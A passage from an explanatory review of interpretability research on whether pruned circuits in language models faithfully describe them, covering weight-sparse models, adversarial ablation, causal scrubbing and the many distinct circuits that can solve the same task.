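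They also tested the circuits in the model trained from scratch. On two of four tasks, including the indirect-object task, ablating the circuit barely reduced performance or improved it, so those circuits were not necessary. But only about 68% of that model's weights were zero, and it had no limit on activity, so the result is weak evidence about models that keep 1 weight in 1,000.

### The replication

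Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits would not pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Among other things, the test requires the behaviour to survive resample ablation of every supposedly irrelevant node. In early experiments, they found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in February, reported more serious problems. Jacob Drori, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, trained four two-layer models, one dense and three weight-sparse, on simple stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" in a simplified indirect-object task, and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

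The main result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, two of the three did, by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges. This difference makes the agreement more informative, since a circuit in a sparse model could have fewer edges just because the whole model has fewer.

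Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that deleting most of the weights from image-recognition transformers after training did not simplify their circuits. With 90% of the weights gone, the circuits had about one-ninth as many weights but slightly more nodes, 15.8–15.9% of the total instead of 15.0%. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights may be different because the computation can adapt to the limit as the model learns, but did not test this in image models.

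Drori then looked at whether the small circuits described the models they came from, and found four kinds of evidence that they often didn't.

In the first, a nonsense task, the target after a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," was "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. There is no reason for the models to have learned this behaviour, yet pruning found a circuit for it that was over 95% accurate. The circuit had about 30 nodes, which is still small, though larger than the roughly 10 nodes needed for the real pronoun task.

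Pruning can create a behaviour by removing nodes that normally cancel others. Suppose one node adds 5 to the logit of "when" after a female name and another subtracts 5. Together they have no effect, but a circuit that keeps only the first will predict "when". Gao's pruning objective makes this more likely because it rewards the right answer, not agreement with the full model. There are also many possible circuits to search, with about 3.6 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000.

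The second problem was that the pruned circuit left out how the model finds the name. In the full model, a head involved in choosing the pronoun attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still gave the right pronoun because the value nodes it kept are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so averaging over all the words passed on the name's gender.

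Some nodes also functioned differently in the pruned model than in the full one. In a circuit for the punctuation task, one node was negative on questions and near zero on other sentences, and it helped determine which of the two marks the model produced. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. In an indirect-object circuit, a node that was negative on female names in the pruned model was positive on male names in the full one. Labels based on these nodes' activity in the circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

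The last test was generalization. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right continuation is "him", for Leo. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so two rules give the right answer on them. One rule chooses the pronoun that matches the first person's gender, and the other chooses the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. If Alex, another male name in the data, replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her".

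The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it could not have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they had followed only the wrong rule. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that generalized well.

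### The layer-norm loophole

Layer normalization causes part of the problem because it amplifies whatever is left after ablation, as it does in self-repair. A few nodes that contribute little in the full model can then have a large effect in the circuit.

Suppose 100 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 10, and the stream has length 50. Rescaling the stream to length 10 leaves 10 × 10/50 = 2 in that direction. Suppose a circuit keeps only five of these nodes, which write 0.5 in total, and its stream has length 2.5. After rescaling, it has 0.5 × 10/2.5 = 2, the same as the full model. With the full model's scaling factor, it would have only 0.5 × 10/50 = 0.1.

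Drori closed this loophole by recording the scaling factors in the full model and using them in the circuit. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalized better to same-gender sentences in the largest model tested this way, but worse in a smaller model. Drori favours fixing the factors on principle, but accepts that this does not solve the whole problem.

The loophole can also distort comparisons between models. Zhang limited it by never letting a circuit's normalization amplify the activations more than the full model's does. Without this limit, circuits from the dense image model agreed much less with their model (0.63 instead of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement fell much less for circuits from a pruned model with 90% of its weights deleted, from 0.74 to 0.70. Without the limit, comparing circuits at equal agreement would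 therefore make the pruned model's circuits look smaller than they should. Nobody has yet shown whether the 16-fold difference between dense and weight-sparse language models depends on the same effect.

Drori blames the pruning algorithm rather than sparse training. An algorithm that searches only for the smallest circuit with a low loss may find one that looks clear because it is simpler than the model's real computation. The next step would be to build a pruning method that measures faithfulness and then check whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits. Readers of the post suggested adversarial ablation as one such method.

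Drori's experiments also used a harsher form of ablation than Gao's, setting removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, although the circuits would have needed about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The OpenAI circuits may therefore be more faithful than Drori's, and the successful prediction about long lists supports at least one of them.

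### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied sparse training without pruning. They examined one MLP weight at a time to find when it matters across the whole range of text the model was trained on.

They set the weight to zero and found the words at which the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for recognizing those places, each written as a piece of code, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers compared the model's loss in different conditions:

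recovery = 1 − (L(rule) − L) / (L(off) − L)

Here L is the normal loss, L(off) is the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and L(rule) is the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies. The inverse is calculated in the same way as recovery, but with the weight active only where the rule does not apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

For example, suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and deleting the weight raises it to 2.010. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply gives 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and one minus the inverse (0.8), so it is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all words. The second condition excludes rules that score well by applying almost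 everywhere.

| Model | Passed on one new text sample | Passed reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights. They depend heavily on the method, and using a different language model to write the rules changed them by up to 30 percentage points. The order of the four models stayed the same, so the difference between sparse and dense models is more reliable than any single percentage. That difference also supports sparse training, and Drori's criticism does not apply to it because no step involved searching for a small circuit. However, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable explanation.

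Some of those weights may have a simple role that the rules could not express. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. A rule based only on the current word scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the rule could also use up to eight previous words. Rules of this kind can't refer to meaning or to distant parts of a text.

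The weights can also show detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights respond to different kinds, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But a collection of rules describing when each weight matters is not yet a circuit, because the rules don't describe what the weights compute.

### A model with few active neurons

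In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina made neuron activity sparse instead of weights. Their model has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, and only the 8 most active neurons in a layer can affect the output at any token. They trained it on short children's stories and intended it as a testbed, a language model whose basic units researchers already know and can use to check other methods.

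The limit made the neurons much easier to describe. A language model read examples of what activates a neuron, wrote a description, and used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in new passages. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for these neurons and 60.5% of the time for neurons in a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers then looked for circuits behind 16 individual predictions, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They added neurons to each circuit one by one and set all the others to zero. They measured faithfulness and completeness as shares of the right word's normal probability, so the ideal values are again 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. With 20 neurons per circuit, faithfulness averaged 1.01 and the median completeness was 0.12.

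These averages hide large differences between prompts:

| Prompt and predicted word | Faithfulness, 20 neurons | Completeness, 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| She drank the hot soup and felt much **better** | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to **eat** | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| She opened the book and started to **read** | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| She brushed her hair and looked in the **mirror** | 1.00 | 0.63 |
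| She put on her shoes and ran out the **door** | 0.91 | 0.71 |

For "mirror", three neurons alone preserved 96% of the probability, but removing those three still left 91%, so other neurons can evidently produce the same word. Even in a model designed to be readable, a very small and almost perfectly faithful circuit can leave out most of what supports a prediction.

The circuits are less selective than they may seem. The model has 40,960 neurons, but only 8 are active per token in each of five layers, so at most 400 can be active over a ten-token prompt. As a control, the researchers removed 11 random neurons and found almost no effect. If they drew these from the whole model, the comparison is weak, because the sample would usually contain no active neurons. The circuits also leave the attention heads unexplained. The researchers selected circuits that scored highly with everything else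 set to zero, which is how Drori's misleading circuits arose.

The model is more informative as a test of other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared what they learned with the layer's real neurons. On average, a neuron's output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest transcoder feature and 0.47 with the closest autoencoder feature. This supports using transcoders to trace computations. But the transcoder did not fully recover the neurons, even though it had as many features as the layer has neurons and the same limit of 8 active at once.

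They also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons related to parts of the body, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time. The experiment shows how superposition can arise when a small layer has to reproduce the work of a larger one. It does not show whether ordinary language models contain as much superposition, because the researchers forced the compression.

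## Pronoun prediction: six components that suffice and 150 that are involved

Drori's pruned circuits were misleading partly because ablation can remove parts of a model that normally cancel one another. One way to catch this is to try many combinations of ablations, including the most damaging ones, instead of ablating everything outside the circuit at once. At Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues used such a test on a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They found that six components alone could predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown", but the model's actual computation seems to involve about 150.

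### How cancelling parts can give any answer

Suppose six parts of a model add +1, −1, +2, −2, +4 and −4 to the logit of "her" minus the logit of "his". Together they add nothing, but choosing which parts to keep can give any whole number from −7 to 7. Keeping only +4 and +1 gives 5, which makes "her" about 150 times as probable as "his", while keeping only −4 and −2 gives −6, which favours "his" even more strongly. Each pair looks like a circuit for a preference that the full model doesn't have.

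The same cancellation can make important parts look irrelevant. Ablating only the part that contributes −4 raises the total from 0 to 4, but ablating all six parts together leaves it at 0, so a researcher who tried only the joint ablation would conclude that none of them matters.

In adversarial ablation, the researcher picks the parts to keep, and an optimization algorithm (the adversary) selects which of the others to ablate to do the most damage. If the researcher keeps +4 and +1, the adversary ablates +2 and leaves the three negative parts on. The total falls from 5 to −2, so the supposed circuit for "her" now favours "his". Only keeping all six parts guarantees the model's true total of 0, so all six count as involved under this test.

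### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced an earlier strict test. Researchers write their explanation as a small graph of steps and match each step to a node in the model. An algorithm then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies a swap should make no difference.

Suppose the explanation is that node A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so A's activation on one should work equally well in a run on the other. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, its activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output and makes all the permitted kinds of swap in the same run. If average performance falls, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

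The Redwood researchers tested an account of what three attention heads compute in a transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The account preserved 88% of the model's performance when it also specified where two of the heads get their information, 84% when it specified this only for the third head, and 72% when it specified this for all three. In a two-layer language model, the standard account of induction preserved 35%, and a version with extra pathways preserved 86%.

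Such scores are hard to judge. One of the researchers later admitted in a comment to being unsure whether they meant an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. In another comment, Buck Shlegeris described the results as negative and as a reason Redwood stopped working on interpretability.

Causal scrubbing can also pass a false explanation, because it averages over inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example with two binary digits, where the right answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first digit, so it is right on half of the four possible inputs. Someone wrongly claims that it returns the second digit. Under this claim, causal scrubbing can replace an input with any other that has the same second digit. The swaps correct some answers and spoil others, but the model is still right half the time, so the false claim gets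 a perfect score.

Choosing the worst permitted swaps would expose the mistake. If 00 and 10 trade places while 01 and 11 stay as they are, the model gets all four answers wrong. Commenters on the post discussed such a worst-case version. One expected it to avoid the cancellation problem but give less information about how wrong an explanation is.

For a related reason, Redwood Research had already proposed in 2022 to let an adversary add to an explanation whatever detail would change the result most. An explanation that leaves out parts working against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, can overestimate how much the remaining parts achieve.

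### Splitting the weights into components

Adversarial parameter decomposition, a 2026 method from Bushnaq and colleagues, builds an adversary into the search for the circuit's units. It splits up the model's weights, whereas autoencoders and transcoders split up its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this approach, but each component took as much memory as the whole network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey switched to much smaller components and tested them on toy models. The 2026 method handles a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It splits the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and leaves the token embeddings whole.

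The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = Σ u(c) v(c)ᵀ + Δ

Each term u(c) v(c)ᵀ is a rank-one matrix and counts as one component. It takes the dot product of the input and v, then multiplies u by the result. If v = (1, 0) and u = (2, 3), an input of (4, 5) gives a dot product of 4 and an output of (8, 12). The last term, Δ, is what the components don't capture, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

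A second network then estimates the importance g of each component at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). To test these estimates, the researchers multiply each component by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is between 0 and 1. An essential component always has a mask of 1, so it stays fully on. A component with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, and one with g = 0.2 can have any mask from 0.2 to 1. Three tests differ only in how they set r:

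- Ordinary masking sets r to 0, so every unneeded component is fully off.
- Stochastic ablation picks r at random for each component.
- Adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to find the values of r that move the output furthest from the original model's.

Ablating only random sets of unneeded components is too weak a test. With 100 such components that can each be on or off, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, so a random sample will almost certainly miss the worst. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they could then find ablations of supposedly unneeded components that made the output worse than random. They therefore train against both random and adversarial ablations, and penalize importance to keep the number of needed components low.

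Another penalty discourages components that combine unrelated jobs. The penalty for a component that is fully important on n tokens in a batch is proportional to n · log₂(1 + n). Ignoring the constant factor, the penalty is 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 for one component that is fully important on eight tokens, and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 in total for two components that are fully important on four tokens each, so training favours two separate components.

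The requirement that unneeded components can be ablated in any combination also rules out inventing a separate component for every training sentence, each of which gives the right output when all the others are off. These components would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but describe a lookup table, like the memorized feature in Olah's toy transcoder. If the adversary switched some of the other components back on, they would interfere and change the output. For the same reason, robust explanations of separate sentences can be combined, since the components needed for one sentence should not disturb the prediction on another.

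Training the decomposition produced 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were ever needed. Each token needed 205 on average. The original model's loss was 2.71. Under stochastic ablation it rose to 2.84, which the model had reached after about 27% of its training. With only the needed components switched on, the loss was 2.94, which matches about 12% of training. So the decomposition loses some of what the model learned even before anyone prunes it for a single prediction.

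The components are specific enough to be useful for editing the model. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that was active on the first character of emoticons. They changed its output so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers say they picked this case because few components seemed to be involved.

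### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the components behind this one prediction, the researchers kept the components fixed and learned new importance values for them. They made these values as small as possible while keeping "her" likely. They did this with and without an adversary and repeated it for "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512.

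| Prediction and pruning method | Components | Probability, ordinary masking | Probability, stochastic ablation | Probability, adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", ordinary masking | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", with an adversary | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six components form two pathways. One has four components and carries the information that the princess is female. Two of these, in the first layer's MLP, respond to "princess", and the other two, in the last layer's attention, copy the result to the position of "lost". The second pathway has two components in a later MLP, one that responds mainly to verbs and one that raises the probability of a pronoun. The verb component depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on "do" and on the first "like", but not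 on the second.

These are also the two strongest pathways in the 150-component graph, so the small graph includes the main contributors. In the full model, ablating the last component of the first pathway changes the top prediction to "his". The same six components also predict "her" after "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895 under ordinary masking. The probability falls to 0.275 under stochastic ablation, so the transfer to a new sentence depends heavily on the rest of the model being off.

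The small graph gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six components can promote "her" but can't suppress other pathways that predict different words. Ordinary masking hides this because it switches those pathways off. When the adversary switches some of them back on, the probability of "her" drops to almost zero.

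The six components also don't explain how the last attention layer locates the word "princess", because none of them belongs to the matrices that compute queries or keys. Drori's pruned pronoun circuit had the same gap. The 150-component graph includes a key component at "princess", which the researchers identify as part of a general tendency to attend to the previous word.

Pruning with stochastic ablation did not solve the problem. It gave a graph of 14 components, and the adversary still pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005. The 150-component graph is far more robust, but its 0.443 is still below the model's 0.586, so it must also be missing something. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 components.

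### The prince

The graph for "his" has a similar structure and shares 95 of the princess graph's 150 components at the same word, including those that detect the verb. As expected, the components that carry femaleness are absent. Even with 160 components in the graph, the adversary reduces the probability of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383.

Ordinary masking again gives a graph of six components in two pathways. The four that carry information from "prince" respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default and switches to "her" only if something indicates a woman. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the prince's six components, the model predicted "his". This is weak evidence by itself, because the graph fails the adversarial test. The ablation in the full model supports a default of "his" more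 directly, since removing the component for femaleness was enough to produce "his".

### A bracket that needs a whole attention layer

In "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Pruning with an adversary leaves 158 components, including attention components in the second, third and fourth layers that move information about the opening bracket to the position of "v".

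The second layer's attention is essential. When the researchers ablated its output components at "v" in the full model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. When they removed the same components from the 158-component graph, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial ablation but stayed at about 1.000 under ordinary masking. A researcher who relied on ordinary masking would have wrongly concluded that the layer's attention has no role in the task.

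The third layer's attention determines which kind of bracket to close. Without its output, the probability of ">" fell to 0.02 while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a bracket but could no longer select the right kind. Part of this layer's query depends on information the second layer has already moved to "v", so the two layers work partly in sequence. The fourth layer matters less, since ablating all but one of its attention output components lowered the probability of ">" only to 0.498.

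The model needs the remaining component in the fourth layer. The researchers think it mainly keeps later activations at their usual size, like a constant, and has no particular connection with brackets. A robust graph has to include components like this, so its size overstates how many steps are specific to the task.

Pruning with ordinary masking found only 14 components for the bracket. Their main pathway runs from the opening bracket to the third layer's attention and then through the last two MLPs. These components do contribute, since ablating two of the MLP components in the full model lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.046. But the pathway bypasses the second layer's attention, which the full model depends on.

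### How strong the adversary should be

An unrestricted adversary would reject good explanations as well as bad ones. In a model with superposition, components that a sentence doesn't need still add small accidental amounts to the output. Suppose 50 of them each add 0.1 to the logit difference and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Normally these amounts cancel, but an adversary that ablates only the negative ones changes the logit difference by 5, enough to overturn most predictions. All 100 components would then seem to be involved, although the model isn't really using any of them.

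Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary when they evaluate a decomposition. It has to use the same r for a component on every passage in a batch, so it can't fit r to the noise in one passage. In another passage, the accidental amounts have different signs, and the 50 components it left on would typically add up to only about 0.7 in either direction. But two parts that add +4 and −4 on every passage would still fail the test, because ablating one of them does damage on every passage. During training, the adversary carries its choices over from one batch to the next and adjusts them only three times per batch, which also makes it hard to exploit the noise in particular passages.

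The result also depends on how many optimization steps the adversary takes. Over a batch of 128 passages, the decomposed model's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. With enough steps, the adversary can therefore still find very damaging combinations of components that the method classed as unneeded. The researchers don't want complete robustness, but they think much more than this is achievable.

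They have no fully satisfying rule for where to stop, but they suggest that an explanation should survive the ablations someone might want to make in practice. For example, a person who removes a model's knowledge of biology needs to know that its other abilities will stay the same. It doesn't matter much if one peculiar combination of ablations, tuned to the noise in one sentence, would change the answer.

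The batch rule offers no protection when the batch is a single sentence, as in the princess example. The adversary had only four steps there, but it could still have exploited some noise. The researchers argue that all 150 components probably play a role, since pruning would otherwise have removed them. But some may have been kept only because the adversary could have used them to do damage, so the true number could be lower than 150. It could also be higher, because the graph's probability is still below the model's own.

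### What this implies for other circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects any circuit found by masking without an adversary, which they say includes "a large fraction" of the literature. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes the weaker claim that there is "some doubt" about most other methods.

The standard scores, faithfulness and completeness, can't rule out hidden cancellation. Suppose a circuit adds 3 to the logit difference, while two neurons outside it add 4 and −4. Ablating both neurons leaves 3, so faithfulness is 1. Ablating the circuit leaves 0, so completeness is also perfect. But if the adversary ablates only the neuron that adds 4, the total falls to −1 and the answer is wrong. Arora and colleagues relied on these two scores, so their results are compatible with hidden cancellation but aren't evidence of it.

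*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a score called "kill". Like completeness, it measures the damage from patching the circuit's own components. The circuit in the example would also get full marks on this score. A test has to separate the two neurons to detect them.

The extent of the problem probably depends on how researchers chose the circuit. The pruning method used by Gao and colleagues rewards any cancellation that helps produce the right answer. Edge Pruning doesn't reward a circuit for outperforming the model, but it can still remove parts that cancel each other out together. For attribution graphs, researchers select features by estimated influence rather than searching for the set with the best score, which leaves less room to exploit cancellation. Goodfire's direct evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, and it concerns graphs its researchers pruned themselves, not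 circuits published by others.

Worst-case tests must also distinguish good circuits from bad ones. Wang and colleagues' worst-case search in GPT-2 small could not separate their two circuits. The princess example is more informative because the adversary clearly separates the two graphs, leaving "her" with a probability of 0.443 in one and almost zero in the other.

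## Different small circuits for the same task

Two searches of the same model can return circuits for the same task that share few edges and both pass the usual tests, although researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task. The model may contain several mechanisms that can each do the task. The difference may instead be an artefact of the search, which may choose almost arbitrarily between edges or assemble a circuit that works only when the rest of the model is off. Or the circuits may carry out the same computation and look different only because they are described in too much detail.

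When trying to switch a behaviour off, it helps to know whether two circuits for it are separate mechanisms or versions of the same one. Disabling either circuit may be enough if they are versions of one mechanism, but if they are separate, the other will keep working.

### Eighty-five circuits for XOR

Large models have too many candidate circuits to list, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. They ran every possible circuit in this network with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

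Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. The researchers labelled a neuron as a logic gate whenever the gate's value was consistent with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It can be labelled an OR gate with a cutoff at 0.5 or an AND gate with a cutoff at 1.5. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 consistent sets of labels.

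The median number of explanations, counted as labelled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit only had to give the right answers, so some of the 85 may differ only in parts that do nothing. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove those, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is a good way to choose among the rest, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, make the same predictions from different basic quantities. If the goal is to predict or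 control a network, several explanations may serve equally well.

### Two edge sets with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their search method, DiscoGP, learns a mask for every edge, as Edge Pruning does, but replaces deleted edges with zeros. It favors small sets of edges that produce right answers and whose removal makes the model fail. After finding one set, they ran the search again with an added penalty for reusing its edges.

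On the indirect-object task, this gave two sets that both chose the right name every time:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the set alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the set | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The sets share 96 of their 2,351 combined edges, an overlap of 4.1%. That is small, but about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. The penalty accounts for much of the difference between the sets. Two runs without it that differed only in their random seeds overlapped by 18.5%.

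Chen and colleagues then collected 20 sets, again using the penalty. The sets averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers take this as evidence that the searches are not converging on a common core. But the sets do seem to share something important, even though it is a tiny part of each. The 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, and 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them.

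### A chain of three edges

The researchers found that three of those 11 edges reach 86.7% accuracy with everything else set to zero. The three form a single chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to the value input of attention head 10.7, and then to the output.

Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers in Wang's circuit, so in the full model it lowers the logit of the right answer. In the three-edge set its queries and keys receive no input, so it should attend equally to every word. "John" appears twice and "Mary" only once, so a head that lowers the logit of each name it attends to should lower John's more, making "Mary" the preferred answer. This account is an inference from the wiring, but it illustrates how, under zero ablation, a set of edges can do the task alone by a method that the full model does not use.

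Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below chance. The chain cannot explain this difference, because removing one edge already breaks it. The edges must also affect the output through other routes.

When the researchers barred the search from using these three edges, they found no set of edges with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They did find good sets after splitting the sentences by the order of the names. But the right answer is then always the first name in one half and always the second in the other, so a set could succeed by position without detecting which name repeats.

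### Why many circuits might exist

Chen and colleagues support their experiments with a counting argument in which the model's output is a sum of contributions from its edges. Suppose there are 20 edges and each contributes a whole number from −10 to 10. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten edges but only 201 possible totals, so at least 920 of the choices must give the same total. If enough choices give the same total, some of them must have few edges in common.

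Each added test sentence weakens the guarantee, because the two sets have to match on every sentence. With three sentences, there are 201³ (about 8.1 million) possible combinations of totals, far more than the number of choices of edges, so a match is no longer certain. A larger model offers many more choices, but a long list of test sentences also produces many more combinations.

The proof leaves out layer normalization and assumes that the effects of edges approximately add up. The counting step shows only that two sets give nearly the same output as each other. The proof also has to assume that these outputs are close to the full model's, because otherwise both sets could give the same wrong answer. The argument makes it plausible that a transformer has many faithful circuits but does not prove it.

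### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) gives a different account of why circuits vary. It kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. In the main task, the model had to continue a list of random words that had begun to repeat, so after "A B C D … A B C", the right answer was "D". The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture weighted by natural frequency. With five Pythia models and three samples of text for each condition, ACDC produced 75 circuits.

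At first the circuits looked specialized. In most models, the circuits for rarer words were larger, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands (38.5% against 36.6% in Pythia-1.4b, the largest model).

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own frequency band and 73.3 points on the others. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words. Only about 1% of the added edges appeared in all three samples.

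In a second test, which did not depend on any circuit, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last word of one prompt into a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is good evidence that the bands share one copying mechanism.

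The researchers also checked whether these tests could detect two mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized answer. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

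The conclusion is limited to simple tasks. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found that edges specific to one band helped with the others. ACDC either kept or removed each edge for the whole prompt, so it could have missed cases where two bands use the same edge at different words.

### A coarser test and a different search

The choice between ablating edges and ablating nodes, which changed the score of Wang's circuit, can also hide differences between small circuits for the same task. Here the strict test keeps only the chosen edges, while the lenient test keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one chosen edge.

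In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% under the strict test and 97% under the lenient one. The strict test shows that the model needs more edges, and that the search can find different combinations of them. A researcher using only the lenient test would have concluded that the common edges were nearly sufficient. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy.

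The researchers also compared ACDC with EAP-IG, keeping the same number of edges for both:

| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy | Overlap of their edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42% | 24% | 60% |
| Pythia-160m | 92% | 15% | 42% |
| Pythia-410m | 96% | 9% | 32% |
| Pythia-1b | 93% | 6% | 36% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 88% | 2% | 28% |

EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so its highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working circuit. It needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach half of the full model's performance. Low overlap between the circuits that two methods find is therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms unless both circuits work. Even at the larger sizes, EAP-IG's circuits did at most 4.6 percentage points better on their own frequency band than on the others, so the main finding does not depend on ACDC alone.

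### Samples, thresholds and ties

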